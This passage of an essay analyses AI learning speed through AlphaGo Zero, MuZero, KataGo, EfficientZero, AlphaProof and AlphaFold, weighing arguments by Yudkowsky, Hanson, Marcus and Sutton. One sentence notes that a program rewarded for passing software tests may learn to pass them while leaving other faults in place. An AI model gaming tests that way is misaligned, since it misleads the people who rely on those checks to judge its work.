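These figures can't be added up to show what percentage of the gain came from the algorithm, because the value of each part depends on the others. The first AlphaGo, for example, had a rating of just under 3,000 on a single machine with all its parts. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that it reached only about 2,400 when it judged positions by rollouts alone, and about 2,200 when it used the value network alone. Adding the value network to rollouts therefore added about 600 points, and adding rollouts to the value network added about 800. Rollouts contributed a lot to that program, but AlphaGo Zero became far stronger without them because its network had become good enough to judge positions on its own.

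Computing power and the algorithm also depend on each other. The 2016 program had plenty of hardware but an older algorithm, and it was a much weaker player. Some evidence about the new algorithm with less hardware comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), in which Thomas Anthony and two colleagues independently developed the same basic training loop and applied it to Hex, a simpler board game. They used a smaller, conventional network and kept rollouts. The loop worked, but it was only part of AlphaGo Zero, which also had a far larger network and the hardware to generate millions of games.

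The evidence supports Yudkowsky in that most of the gain required a better algorithm. It gives less support to the idea that one laboratory's insight was enough, because two groups found the loop at about the same time and residual networks came from image-recognition research. Smaller details also mattered, and someone who could describe the method in a page could still struggle to make it work. Tian complained that DeepMind had released neither its code nor its trained network and had not analysed which factors were critical. *ELF OpenGo* later identified several important settings that the description of AlphaZero had left ambiguous.

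### What the designers supplied

The title of DeepMind's paper describes AlphaGo Zero as mastering Go "without human knowledge". Its designers gave it no advice about good moves, but they did supply the following:

- The rules of Go, including how to score a finished game.
- A perfect simulator. The program could calculate exactly what position would follow any move, so it could look ahead without making mistakes about the board.
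- The symmetries of the board. Rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value, so DeepMind turned each training position into eight. During search, the program also rotated or reflected positions at random before evaluating them.
- The search procedure, which the program used from its first game and did not have to discover.
- Tuned settings. DeepMind chose those for the search by Bayesian optimisation, an automatic way of deciding which combination of settings to try next.

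Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that all this amounted to substantial innate structure, meaning structure that a system has before it learns anything. Marcus, a psychologist, objected to DeepMind's claim that the program had started *tabula rasa*, or as a blank slate. He wrote the abilities of any agent as

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a. AlphaGo Zero had a tree search, a representation of the board and the rules. It also had convolutional layers, which build in the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears on the board. In Marcus's view these choices reflected the designers' knowledge of Go. One of them was Fan Hui, the European champion, and ten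 had worked on the first AlphaGo.

Marcus's best evidence is a comparison with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games. It learned from the screen pixels and the score, with no rules, game-specific representation, use of symmetries or tree search. Marcus thought it could not have reached a high level at Go without changes, and inferred that AlphaGo's extra structure explained part of its success. This is plausible, and the 2,130 points that search added are consistent with it. However, he had no result for the Atari system at Go. He suspected that DeepMind had tried it and not reported the failure, but he offered no evidence.

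Marcus is right that AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate, but his argument is weaker against the premise that the program used none of the knowledge people had built up about playing Go well. Human beginners are also given the rules, and knowing the rules is not enough to tell which moves are good. Most of the other items on the list concern how to search and learn. They are human knowledge too, but they are more a part of the algorithm than knowledge about Go, and some of them are useful in other games.

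Marcus also raised an objection that bears on the step from Go to general AI. DeepMind's strategy was to start with a successful program and keep removing built-in parts. Marcus argued that if a small set of built-in parts is enough for one class of tasks, we can expect it to work for similar tasks, but with less confidence the more the tasks differ. For example, the strategy game *Diplomacy* requires players to form alliances, which may call for some built-in understanding of other people's intentions. Marcus admitted that his own proposal, that AI needs a richer set of innate parts, was also largely untested.

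### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero is a partial test of how much the built-in parts mattered. Silver and colleagues report in their paper that they removed the use of symmetries, because chess and shogi do not have them, and stopped tuning the search for each game. They used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, except that they scaled the random noise used for exploration to the number of legal moves. AlphaZero still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days at Go. But DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's training games, so extra computing power could have made up for the removal of symmetries and game-specific tuning.

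The algorithm also worked for chess, although chess and shogi were harder tests of the network design than Go. A Go stone interacts directly with its neighbours, and the same local pattern can occur anywhere on the board, which suits convolutional layers well. In chess, a queen can cross the whole board in one move, and pawns only move forwards. AlphaZero still beat the chess program Stockfish, while searching about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

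Engineers still had to translate each game into numbers for the network. *Learning to Play* describes a scheme that represents chess moves with 73 layers of 8 by 8 squares, whereas a move in Go is a single choice of point. Other schemes also worked but made training somewhat less efficient.

MuZero, which learned without being given the rules, is the strongest reply to Marcus on that point. One learned function turns the current position into a set of numbers. A second takes those numbers and a possible move, and predicts the next set of numbers and any immediate reward. The network also predicts good moves and the final result from any such set. The search looks ahead using only these predictions, so it needs no simulator. The numbers do not have to describe the board accurately, as long as they lead to good predictions of rewards, moves and results.

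MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record on 57 Atari games. Marcus had expected a system that played both board games and video games to need more innate machinery than a system that played only one kind. MuZero played both, and needed less knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero. But it still had convolutional layers and a built-in tree search, and when it played real games during training, a separate program applied the rules and supplied the result. So MuZero is much stronger evidence against the objection about the rules than against the objection about search.

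DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so these programs also show that a general algorithm can produce narrow systems. A laboratory with such an algorithm could make fast gains in several domains by training a new network for each, without hiring experts in every one. It would then have a collection of narrow programs, each useless for tasks it had not been trained for. People would still have to choose the next task, define success and start the training.

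### Computing power against detail

In 2019 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, drew a broader conclusion from cases like Go. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that researchers often build their own knowledge of a domain into their systems, which helps at first. But general methods based on search and learning eventually do better, because they improve with more computation, which keeps getting cheaper. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He called the lesson bitter because researchers would rather succeed through their own understanding of the problem.

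Hanson claims that complex detail matters more than architecture in broad systems. Sutton also thought that the contents of minds are enormously complex, and he concluded that researchers should build only the methods that can discover such complexity. They could both be right that a general AI must contain a huge amount of detail, but Hanson expects people to build most of it, while Sutton expects learning methods to discover it.

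Sutton and Marcus disagree mainly about how to count what researchers build into a system. Both accept that modern networks have convolution built in. Marcus considers this a valuable piece of innate knowledge, while Sutton treats it as very little compared with what researchers used to build in. Marcus also lists tree search as innate structure, while Sutton considers it one of the two great general methods.

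Go fits Sutton's lesson well, since AlphaGo Zero replaced human knowledge with search and learning, and became stronger. But his examples mostly concern one domain at a time, and in each case researchers had a clear measure of success and many years to find a suitable method. The examples do not test Hanson's claim, which is about systems with a scope close to that of a whole economy. Sutton also gives computing power a larger role than Yudkowsky did in his post on AlphaGo Zero. On Sutton's account, a good algorithm is valuable because it can turn more computation into more skill, so a rapid gain may have to wait until the hardware is cheap enough.

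### Learning algorithms that machines discover

In all these cases, people designed the learning algorithm, and that took decades. If machines could design better ones, Sutton's lesson would apply to the algorithm too. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes an attempt to learn from data an entire update rule, which determines how a program changes its parameters after experience. It was then an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to basic concepts that researchers had worked out by hand, such as the value function, which predicts future reward.

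Five years later, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), by a DeepMind team, reported much stronger results in *Nature*. The method used two levels of learning. At the lower level, a population of agents (programs that act and receive rewards) learned to play many games. At the upper level, a second neural network served as the agents' update rule. It took in an agent's actions and predictions and produced targets for updating both its choice of actions and its predictions. The researchers then adjusted this second network so that agents trained by it would earn more reward. They left the meaning of some of the agents' predictions open, and some of these came to anticipate large rewards, or moments when the agent would become less certain about what to do.

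The team named one of the rules Disco57, after the 57 Atari games on which it was developed. It scored 13.86 on those games, which Oh and colleagues report as higher than any earlier hand-designed rule. This is an interquartile mean, an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1. Results on other benchmarks are better evidence of generality, because the rule was developed on these games. Disco57 also performed well on benchmarks not used to discover it: ProcGen, which has computer-generated video-game levels, the survival game Crafter, and the dungeon game NetHack. Another rule, Disco103, was developed on a larger and more varied set of environments and performed even better.

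Oh and colleagues conclude that automated methods may in future lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms. So far, their method has discovered only one part of the algorithm, the learning rule. People still chose the agents' network design, the environments, the rewards and the procedure for improving the rule. The environments were all simulations that could provide huge amounts of experience, and the researchers could score each candidate rule automatically, as DeepMind could with Go programs.

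Another approach is to have a language model write the algorithm as code. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly changes programs and keeps the better ones. AlphaEvolve found a new learning method for games with hidden information, such as poker, that outperformed the best existing methods in the paper's tests. Such code is easier to read than a rule stored in a neural network. But Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, noted a severe lack of comparisons between ways of discovering learning algorithms, so it is hard to say which approach will achieve the most.

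Disco103's advantage blurs the distinction between algorithm and content. Its update rule is part of the algorithm, since it determines how an agent learns, but the rule was learned from a lot of experience and improved when that experience became more varied. This supports Yudkowsky's view that learning methods can improve quickly without people adding parts by hand. It is also consistent with Hanson's emphasis on accumulation, because a better general method may depend on experience of many different environments.

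## Four ways to measure learning speed

Yudkowsky measures learning speed in calendar time when he compares three days with centuries. Calendar time depends heavily on how many chips a developer can run at once. Three other measures give different results for the same program. Experience is how much the learner practices, which in Go means the number of games it plays. Computation is the number of additions and multiplications the learner carries out, and researchers can estimate a rough equivalent for a brain. Research effort is the work that goes into producing the learner.

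| Measure | AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | One professional | All human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 3 days | 15 years* | more than 2,500 years |
| Experience | 4.9 million games | 27,000 games* | 50 billion games* |
| Computation, in operations | 3 × 10^22* | 2 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^24* | 4 × 10^28 to 4 × 10^30* |
| Research effort | about 50 years of work on Go programs | evolution of the human brain | evolution of the human brain |

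The asterisks mark rough estimates. The professional in the table studies Go for eight hours a day over 15 years and plays five games a day. The last column represents the equivalent of a million people each playing 100 one-hour games a year for 1,000 years. Some of these guesses about human players could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Games played

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games at about 19 a second. A person playing five games a day would need about 2,700 years to play that many. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, counted only the first 2.5 million or so games, because by then the program had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol. A person playing one-hour games without a break would need about 285 years to play that smaller number.

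By this measure AlphaGo Zero learned slowly, because it played about 180 times as many games as the professional in the table. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, made this objection about its successor, AlphaZero, which trained on far more games than any expert plays in a lifetime. He concluded that AlphaZero had no advantage over the brain in sample efficiency, the amount of skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience.

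All human players together, however, have played about 10,000 times as many games as AlphaGo Zero did, on the guesses above. Even if only 1,000 strong players at a time contributed to the theory of the game, they would have played about 50 million games, ten times AlphaGo Zero's total. But it is mainly the two players who learn from a human game, whereas AlphaGo Zero used all its games to train one network.

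So it matters whether we compare AlphaGo Zero with one person or with the human Go tradition. Yudkowsky compared it with the tradition, and his post refers to AI thoughts fast enough to get through centuries of human-style learning in three days. This claim is about speed of thought, and it doesn't require the program to learn more from each game than a person does.

Carey suggested that a learner with some existing knowledge might need much less experience, and gave the first AlphaGo as an example, since it learned from 160,000 human games. But this count leaves out the more than 30 million games that AlphaGo then played against itself. The network chose its moves in those games without any search, so they took much less computation, and counting games alone can also be misleading.

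### Four chips or several thousand

Yudkowsky writes at the start of his post that AlphaGo Zero "uses 4 TPUs". The finished program did play its matches on a machine with four TPUs, but DeepMind could not have trained it on four chips in three days. Oren Etzioni, of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, apparently mistook those four chips for the training hardware when he praised DeepMind for training the system "in 40 days, on four TPUs".

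*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) estimates that DeepMind would have needed about 6,380 TPUs to play 4.9 million games of self-play in 72 hours, plus 64 GPUs to update the network. Each move took about 0.4 seconds, so one machine could make 648,000 moves in that time. At an average of 211 moves per game, the games contain about 1.03 billion moves, which would have required about 1,595 machines with four TPUs each.

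Silver and colleagues give the 64 GPUs but not the number of machines that played the training games, so the larger figure is an inference, which assumes that each self-play search used all four of a machine's TPUs. With 150 moves per game, the figure would be about 4,500 TPUs, and *Zero performance*, a message to the Computer-go mailing list, mentions an estimate of more than 1,500. Even the lowest of these figures is hundreds of times larger than four TPUs.

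On one four-TPU machine, the same games would have taken about 13 years. The program would have done the same amount of computation and reached the same skill, but its calendar time would have been close to a human professional's. DeepMind could shorten 13 years to three days because thousands of self-play games can run at the same time.

### Operations in chips and brains

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) describes a way to estimate how much computation a training run took. It counts the operations in one pass through the network and multiplies them by the number of passes. The network in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run had about 40 convolutional layers. Each layer combined 256 input values with 256 filters over a 3-by-3 patch around every point on the board, which comes to

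361 × 9 × 256 × 256 × 2 ≈ 4.3 × 10^8 operations

The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition in each step. Forty layers need about 1.7 × 10^10 operations per position. The program evaluated about 1,600 positions for each of 1.03 billion moves, so self-play took roughly 3 × 10^22 operations in total. Updating the network from these games added less than 1%.

Published estimates are higher. Carey gives OpenAI's figure as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10^23 operations (one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day). Epoch AI's *Tracking Large Scale AI Models* also puts AlphaGo Zero above 10^23. These figures fit the 40-day run much better than the three-day one. The 40-day run had six times as many games and a network twice as deep, and the same counting method gives about 3 × 10^23 operations for it. OpenAI aimed only for its estimate to be correct within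 a factor of two or three.

This was a very large amount of computation for 2017. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, found that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero each used over ten times as much as any earlier model. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. Very few organisations could have afforded the experiment. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates that the three-day run would cost about $3 million and the 40-day run about $35 million at the public price for renting TPUs, though Carey thought Google's own costs were around a tenth of the public price.

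Estimates for the brain are far less certain. Carey uses a collection by AI Impacts that ranges from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations a second, with a median of 10^18. The low figure is an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and the high one is for simulating the brain's chemistry in detail. Over 18 years, these rates give totals from about 2 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^33 operations. Carey notes that simulating a brain may take far more computation than the brain itself uses to think. Cannell gives a narrower range of 10^23 to 10^25 operations over 32 years. He bases it on the number of signals that pass between brain cells and how many operations a chip might need to match them. The table uses his rates.

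On the lowest estimate of the brain's computation, AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used slightly more computation than a brain does in its first 18 years. On the median estimate, it used about 20,000 times less. The estimates are too far apart to show whether the program learned more or less efficiently than a person. Energy is easier to compare. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* calculates that the run drew as much power as 12,760 human brains, which over three days is as much energy as one brain uses in about 105 years.

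### KataGo's savings

Later programs needed much less computation to learn Go. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which also began with random play and used no human games. ELF OpenGo had trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years, which is about a fiftieth as much computation.

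KataGo's main run took 4.2 million games, not many fewer than AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million. The comparison is loose because the two programs finished at different strengths, but it suggests that KataGo saved far more computation than experience. Part of the saving came from running fewer simulations per move. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 before every move, while KataGo at first ran 600 on a random quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest, an average of 225. Wu also saved computation by starting with a small network and moving to larger ones as training went on.

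The short searches addressed a conflict in AlphaGo Zero's method. Each game produces a training target for every move but only one result, so the network needs many games to learn to predict the winner. But the searches must be long enough to find better moves than the network would propose by itself, and long searches slow the games down. KataGo used short searches for most moves to finish more games, and trained only on the turns with a full search.

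Wu also gave the network more to learn from each game by training it to predict the final score and which player would own each point on the board. Suppose Black loses because of a misjudged corner. A network trained only on the result needs many games to learn that the corner was the problem. If it also predicts who will own each point, the error shows up in the corner straight away.

Much of KataGo's improvement came from general techniques, but predicting ownership is specific to Go, as are some of the features that Wu added to the network's input. He found that these features still significantly improved learning. AlphaGo Zero had become very strong without such help, but KataGo showed that human knowledge of the game could save a lot of computation.

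Developers used some of the compute they saved for more training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that later KataGo networks had more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, about 30 times as much as the run that surpassed ELF OpenGo.

### Fifty years of Go programs

The three-day figure also leaves out the work people did before the run started. Programmers wrote the first Go programs in the 1960s, about 50 years before AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues describe two earlier programs that also learned Go through self-play. NeuroGo used a neural network whose design reflected human knowledge of territory and of which stones are connected. RLGO scored a position by adding up values it had learned for every 3-by-3 pattern of stones. Both reached only a weak amateur level. Programs using Monte Carlo tree search reached a strong amateur level with the help of many hand-chosen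 features.

The three days also exclude DeepMind's own preparation. The team tuned the search settings with a network from a preliminary run, and tuned them again before the 40-day run. The *Nature* paper has 17 authors, who could draw on two years of work on earlier versions of AlphaGo.

Research effort is hard to measure with a single number, and few projects publish the person-years they spent. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) used computation instead. He catalogued 36 innovations in the training of two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation went into developing each one. Among the innovations that used significant resources, the computation needed doubled every year. If that continues, short training runs will depend on a growing number of experiments that aren't counted as part of the run.

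Research effort differs from the other measures because later developers do not have to repeat it. Wu, the only author of the KataGo paper, could start from DeepMind's published method. A human professional also starts with a brain that took a very long time to evolve. Carey reports an estimate that simulating the evolution of nervous systems would take at least 3 × 10^21 petaflop/s-days, around a billion billion times OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero. He expects AI developers to avoid nearly all of that computation because people will design most of the learning algorithm.

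### One training run and a whole field

Yudkowsky cited two periods that measure different speeds. The three days of training measure how fast one system learns once its method is ready, and the two years of progress in Go programs measure how fast researchers improve their methods.

A single system can train quickly while its field advances slowly, or the reverse. Today a developer can train a strong Go program from scratch in days because the method exists, even if nobody has improved that method for years. A field could also advance quickly through a series of systems that each took a year to train.

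The field's measured speed also depends on the starting date. DeepMind's programs gained about 2,000 Elo points between the version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015 and the paper on AlphaGo Zero two years later, but computer Go had taken around four decades to reach the level of strong amateurs. Measured from the first programs, progress was slow for most of the field's history and then extremely fast near the top of the human range. This supports both Yudkowsky's point that capability can rise suddenly after a change in method and Hanson's point that many smaller steps may have to come first.

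### EfficientZero and an argument about jumps

In 2021 EfficientZero, a version of MuZero, brought sample efficiency into another debate about AI progress. It learned Atari video games from 100,000 steps of play per game, or about two hours. MuZero Reanalyze, an earlier version that needed less new play because it learned again from stored frames, reached higher scores than EfficientZero but trained on 200 million frames, or more than 900 hours. Without this reuse, MuZero needed 20 billion frames.

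Yudkowsky discussed the result that November with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano expected progress to be fairly steady wherever many people were working on a valuable problem. Yudkowsky thought that EfficientZero, if its results held up, contradicted this view in an area close to general AI. EfficientZero's average score was about 2.8 times the previous best, but Yudkowsky considered that figure almost meaningless. He wanted to know how much more play an older program would have needed to do equally well. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that MuZero Reanalyze would have needed about four times as much.

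Christiano thought the true factor was probably higher than four, but he was not very surprised. By his rough estimates, progress in the previous two years had been fourfold and then twofold. MuZero was also the wrong comparison, because it had never been the best at learning from so little play. A small academic group had the best results with its method, SPR. Christiano argued that combining SPR's way of predicting the game with MuZero's search would have been an obvious improvement, and that few people had tried it because MuZero was hard to reproduce.

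Yudkowsky replied that the decisive advance towards general AI might also come from an area that few people had worked on. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this not happening. He expected large investments in any line of research long before it could transform the world, which would leave fewer easy improvements to find. Both men accepted that neglected areas can produce jumps, so EfficientZero could not settle their disagreement about whether the research that leads to general AI will be neglected. By late 2026 the leading AI companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year. This makes Christiano's assumption look much more plausible for the methods they use now, but not necessarily for a method they have overlooked.

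EfficientZero's main improvement resembled KataGo's. MuZero learned to look ahead only from rewards, results and good moves, which amount to a few numbers at each step. EfficientZero also predicted the next situation and compared that prediction with what the network computed from the next screen. This comparison involves hundreds of numbers, so the program learned more from the same two hours of play. Christiano doubted that this was anything like how people learn a video game quickly.

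### How much feedback a result contains

Critics of reinforcement learning on language models call it information-poor for a similar reason. A model may write thousands of words to solve a problem, and the training program then tells it only whether the answer was correct. Information theory puts a limit on what this can teach. If the model succeeds with probability p, one result provides on average

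H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail result provides an average of 1 bit of information when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning is therefore especially slow on problems that a model almost never solves. When a model learns to predict text, by contrast, it gets feedback on every word.

The same limit applied to AlphaGo Zero. The results of its 4.9 million games contained at most 4.9 million bits, or about 600 kilobytes. It could still learn a lot because its search also supplied better moves to imitate, so computation made up for the shortage of feedback. The formula measures only how much information a result contains, not how useful it is. One bit showing whether a proof is correct may be more useful to a mathematician than a page of predictable text.

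Researchers were still working on these trade-offs in 2026. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo as its closest precedent and tests several ways to get more from limited hardware, including choosing which old positions to learn from again, starting games from stored positions, and sharing the search when different moves lead to the same position. It cautions that a technique that helps in Go may not help in chess, because long Go games and heavily searched chess positions call for different uses of computing power. Wu's results and EfficientZero's show that large savings are possible, but both came in games, with a clear score and unlimited practice.

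### Which measure to use

Experience is the most useful measure for forecasting which domains AI will master next, because a program that needs millions of attempts can learn fast only where attempts are quick and easy to make. Experience also matters for forecasts of general AI. Carey thought general intelligence should take more examples to learn than Go does, since it covers a wider range of tasks, though existing knowledge could reduce the number.

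Computation matters more for who can build such a system and how soon others can copy it. In 2017, training a program like AlphaGo Zero took thousands of specialised chips. Two years later, a developer could use KataGo's code to train a program to the level of a strong amateur in days on a single GPU. A lead that depends on hardware can disappear quickly when more efficient methods become public. Research effort is the best of the four measures for the debate about whether a few insights are enough, because it includes the failed approaches and small improvements that came before a short training run.

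Calendar time is a poor measure of how well a system learns, but it can be the most important one for risk. Safety testers, competitors and governments all need time to respond to a new capability. If a system becomes dangerous within three days, they have little time to respond, even if it used 180 times as much practice as a person would need. A company that already owns thousands of chips can also shorten the next run, as DeepMind did.

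That works only if the practice can be sped up or run in parallel. Suppose a robot had to learn from 4.9 million physical trials of an hour each. One robot working day and night would need about 560 years, and even 1,000 robots would need almost seven months.

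## What makes a domain quick to learn

A robot learns slowly because it has to practice in the physical world, a delay that Go programs don't face. *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI*, a 2018 essay, argued that Go has every property that makes a task easy to learn by trial and error, and that its only real difficulty is the huge number of possible moves. Chance plays no part, both players see the whole board, every game ends, and a computer can simulate and score games quickly. The essay described the video game *Dota 2* as lacking some of these properties and still far beyond AI. A year later, OpenAI's program beat the world champions at a restricted version of *Dota 2*. By then, self-taught programs had also done well at no-limit poker, where players hide their cards (Quanta Magazine, 2018). A domain can therefore be quick to learn without having all of Go's properties,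 though some of them matter a lot.

### Five useful properties

A program that knows the rules of its domain can work out the result of an action without trying it. Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality* quotes a 2018 interview in which Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, called board games "quite easy in some ways" for this reason, and the real world much trickier. A program that doesn't know the rules has to learn from experience how its surroundings respond. MuZero learned this in games, where experience is easy to generate.

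An exact simulator that takes little compute lets a program practise millions of times. Knowing a domain's rules doesn't guarantee such a simulator. Meteorologists know the equations for moving air, but a detailed forecast takes a supercomputer, and small errors grow, making the forecast useless after a couple of weeks. A learner without a good simulator has to practise in the real world, in real time.

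The score should be automatic, so that training never has to wait for a person. If someone had spent one minute judging each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games, the judging would have taken over nine years without a break. The score should also be faithful, meaning that a higher score reflects better performance at what people want. A program rewarded for passing a set of software tests may learn to pass them and leave other faults in place.

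Opponents that improve with the learner keep the task at the right difficulty. A beginner program that played only against Lee Sedol would lose every game, and the results would teach it nothing. In self-play each side wins about half the time, which is when a result carries the most information. But self-play can cycle through strategies without improving, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who switches to paper to beat rock then loses to scissors. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of *StarCraft II* players in 2019, therefore trained against a large collection of rivals, including older versions of itself.

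Finally, a domain is quicker to learn if mistakes do no harm. AlphaGo Zero began by playing random moves against itself, and although one side lost each game, the losses hurt no one. A drug developer can't give patients random compounds, so it must test cautiously and learns from fewer failures.

The table gives a rough judgement of how seven domains compare.

| Domain | Known rules | Cheap, exact simulator | Automatic, faithful score | Opponents that improve with the learner | Mistakes cost nothing |
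|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| StarCraft | Yes | Yes, but slower | Yes | Yes, but progress can be circular | Yes |
| Formal mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a given statement | No, but problems vary in difficulty | Yes |
| Protein structure | Partly | No | Only for proteins that someone has measured | No | Yes, for a wrong prediction |
| Software | Yes | Mostly | Partly, through tests | No, but tasks vary in difficulty | Only before release |
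| Drug trials | No | No | Slow and incomplete | No | No |
| Running a business | No | No | Slow, and luck affects it | Rivals improve, but not in step | No |

*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) describes the pattern in the table's upper rows as a known recipe, in which a powerful learner repeatedly outperforms people when its environment takes few resources to run. Its examples range from AlphaGo to language models that won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the table doesn't fit protein structure well, because AI advanced very quickly there even though the domain lacks most of the five properties.

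### AlphaProof and the proof checker

Formal mathematics is the domain outside games that most resembles Go. Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language, and other mathematicians check them by reading. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, every step is precise enough for a small program called the kernel to check. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that treats proving a theorem in Lean as a one-player game.

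The position in this game consists of the facts available so far and the goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. Each tactic costs one point, so AlphaProof prefers short proofs. If a tactic splits the problem into several goals, the program has to prove all of them, and the longest branch determines the score:

G = −1 + min(G₁, G₂, …)

G is the score from the current position, and G₁, G₂ and so on are the scores of the separate goals. If the first tactic leaves one goal that takes 3 more steps and another that takes 7, G is −8. If it leaves two goals of 5 steps each, G is −6, although the total work is the same, so the program learns to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

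A neural network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search based on AlphaZero's explores the proposals. A tactic can be almost any line of text, so the program can't list every option, as AlphaZero can in Go. It samples a few tactics from the network, and more at positions the search visits often.

A Go program can generate its own practice through self-play, because every game begins with an empty board and play leads from there to all the other positions. Mathematics has no opponent and no such starting point, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) identifies translating problems into Lean by hand as the bottleneck. DeepMind trained a version of its language model Gemini to translate them, and turned about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each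 problem. In a test on 50 olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right. Its errors did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

Another program chose which problems AlphaProof practised. It favoured new problems and those AlphaProof solved only some of the time over those AlphaProof always or never solved. This helped keep the practice at a suitable difficulty, much as an evenly matched opponent does in Go.

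AlphaProof also relied on human knowledge far more than AlphaGo Zero did. Before reinforcement learning, its network trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 steps from proofs people had written in Lean. One likely reason is that a random game of Go still has a winner, whereas a random series of tactics almost never proves anything. Without some initial skill, the program would have had almost no successes to learn from.

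The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 TPUs running for 20 days. Translating the practice problems took more, about 100,000 TPU-days.

At the 2024 olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each problem it solved, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

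AlphaProof spent those days training on variants of each problem. DeepMind generated hundreds of thousands of variants per problem, including simpler and more general versions. On a set of past olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved 43.7% with a search using 12 TPU-hours per problem, and 58.3% with the extra training, which used 500 TPU-days per problem. After this training, it solved 75.7% of the number theory problems but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The translator that produced its practice problems was also much worse at combinatorics than at algebra, so a shortage of good practice problems may explain part of the weakness, though combinatorics might simply be harder for this method.

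*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* claims that checking proofs with Lean's kernel completely eliminates false reasoning. The kernel guarantees that a proved statement follows from Lean's axioms, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. It also scores only proofs, and Hubert and colleagues point out that research mathematics involves building theories with new concepts, and that how to judge which ideas are interesting remains an open question.

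### AlphaFold and decades of measurements

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) dates the first experimental measurements of these shapes to the 1950s. Determining a single structure can take months or years. By 2021 researchers had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known amino acid sequences. Predicting the shape from the sequence alone had been an open problem for more than 50 years.

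*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the DeepMind system that came close to solving this problem. The team entered the second version of AlphaFold in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that experimenters have measured but not yet published. Its median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a 2025 review, reports that AlphaFold got 244.0 on CASP's summary score and the runner-up got 92.1. Hassabis and Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

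AlphaFold begins by searching databases for related proteins and lining up their sequences. If two amino acids touch, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, because the protein might not work otherwise. Positions that change together across many related proteins are therefore likely to be close in the folded protein.

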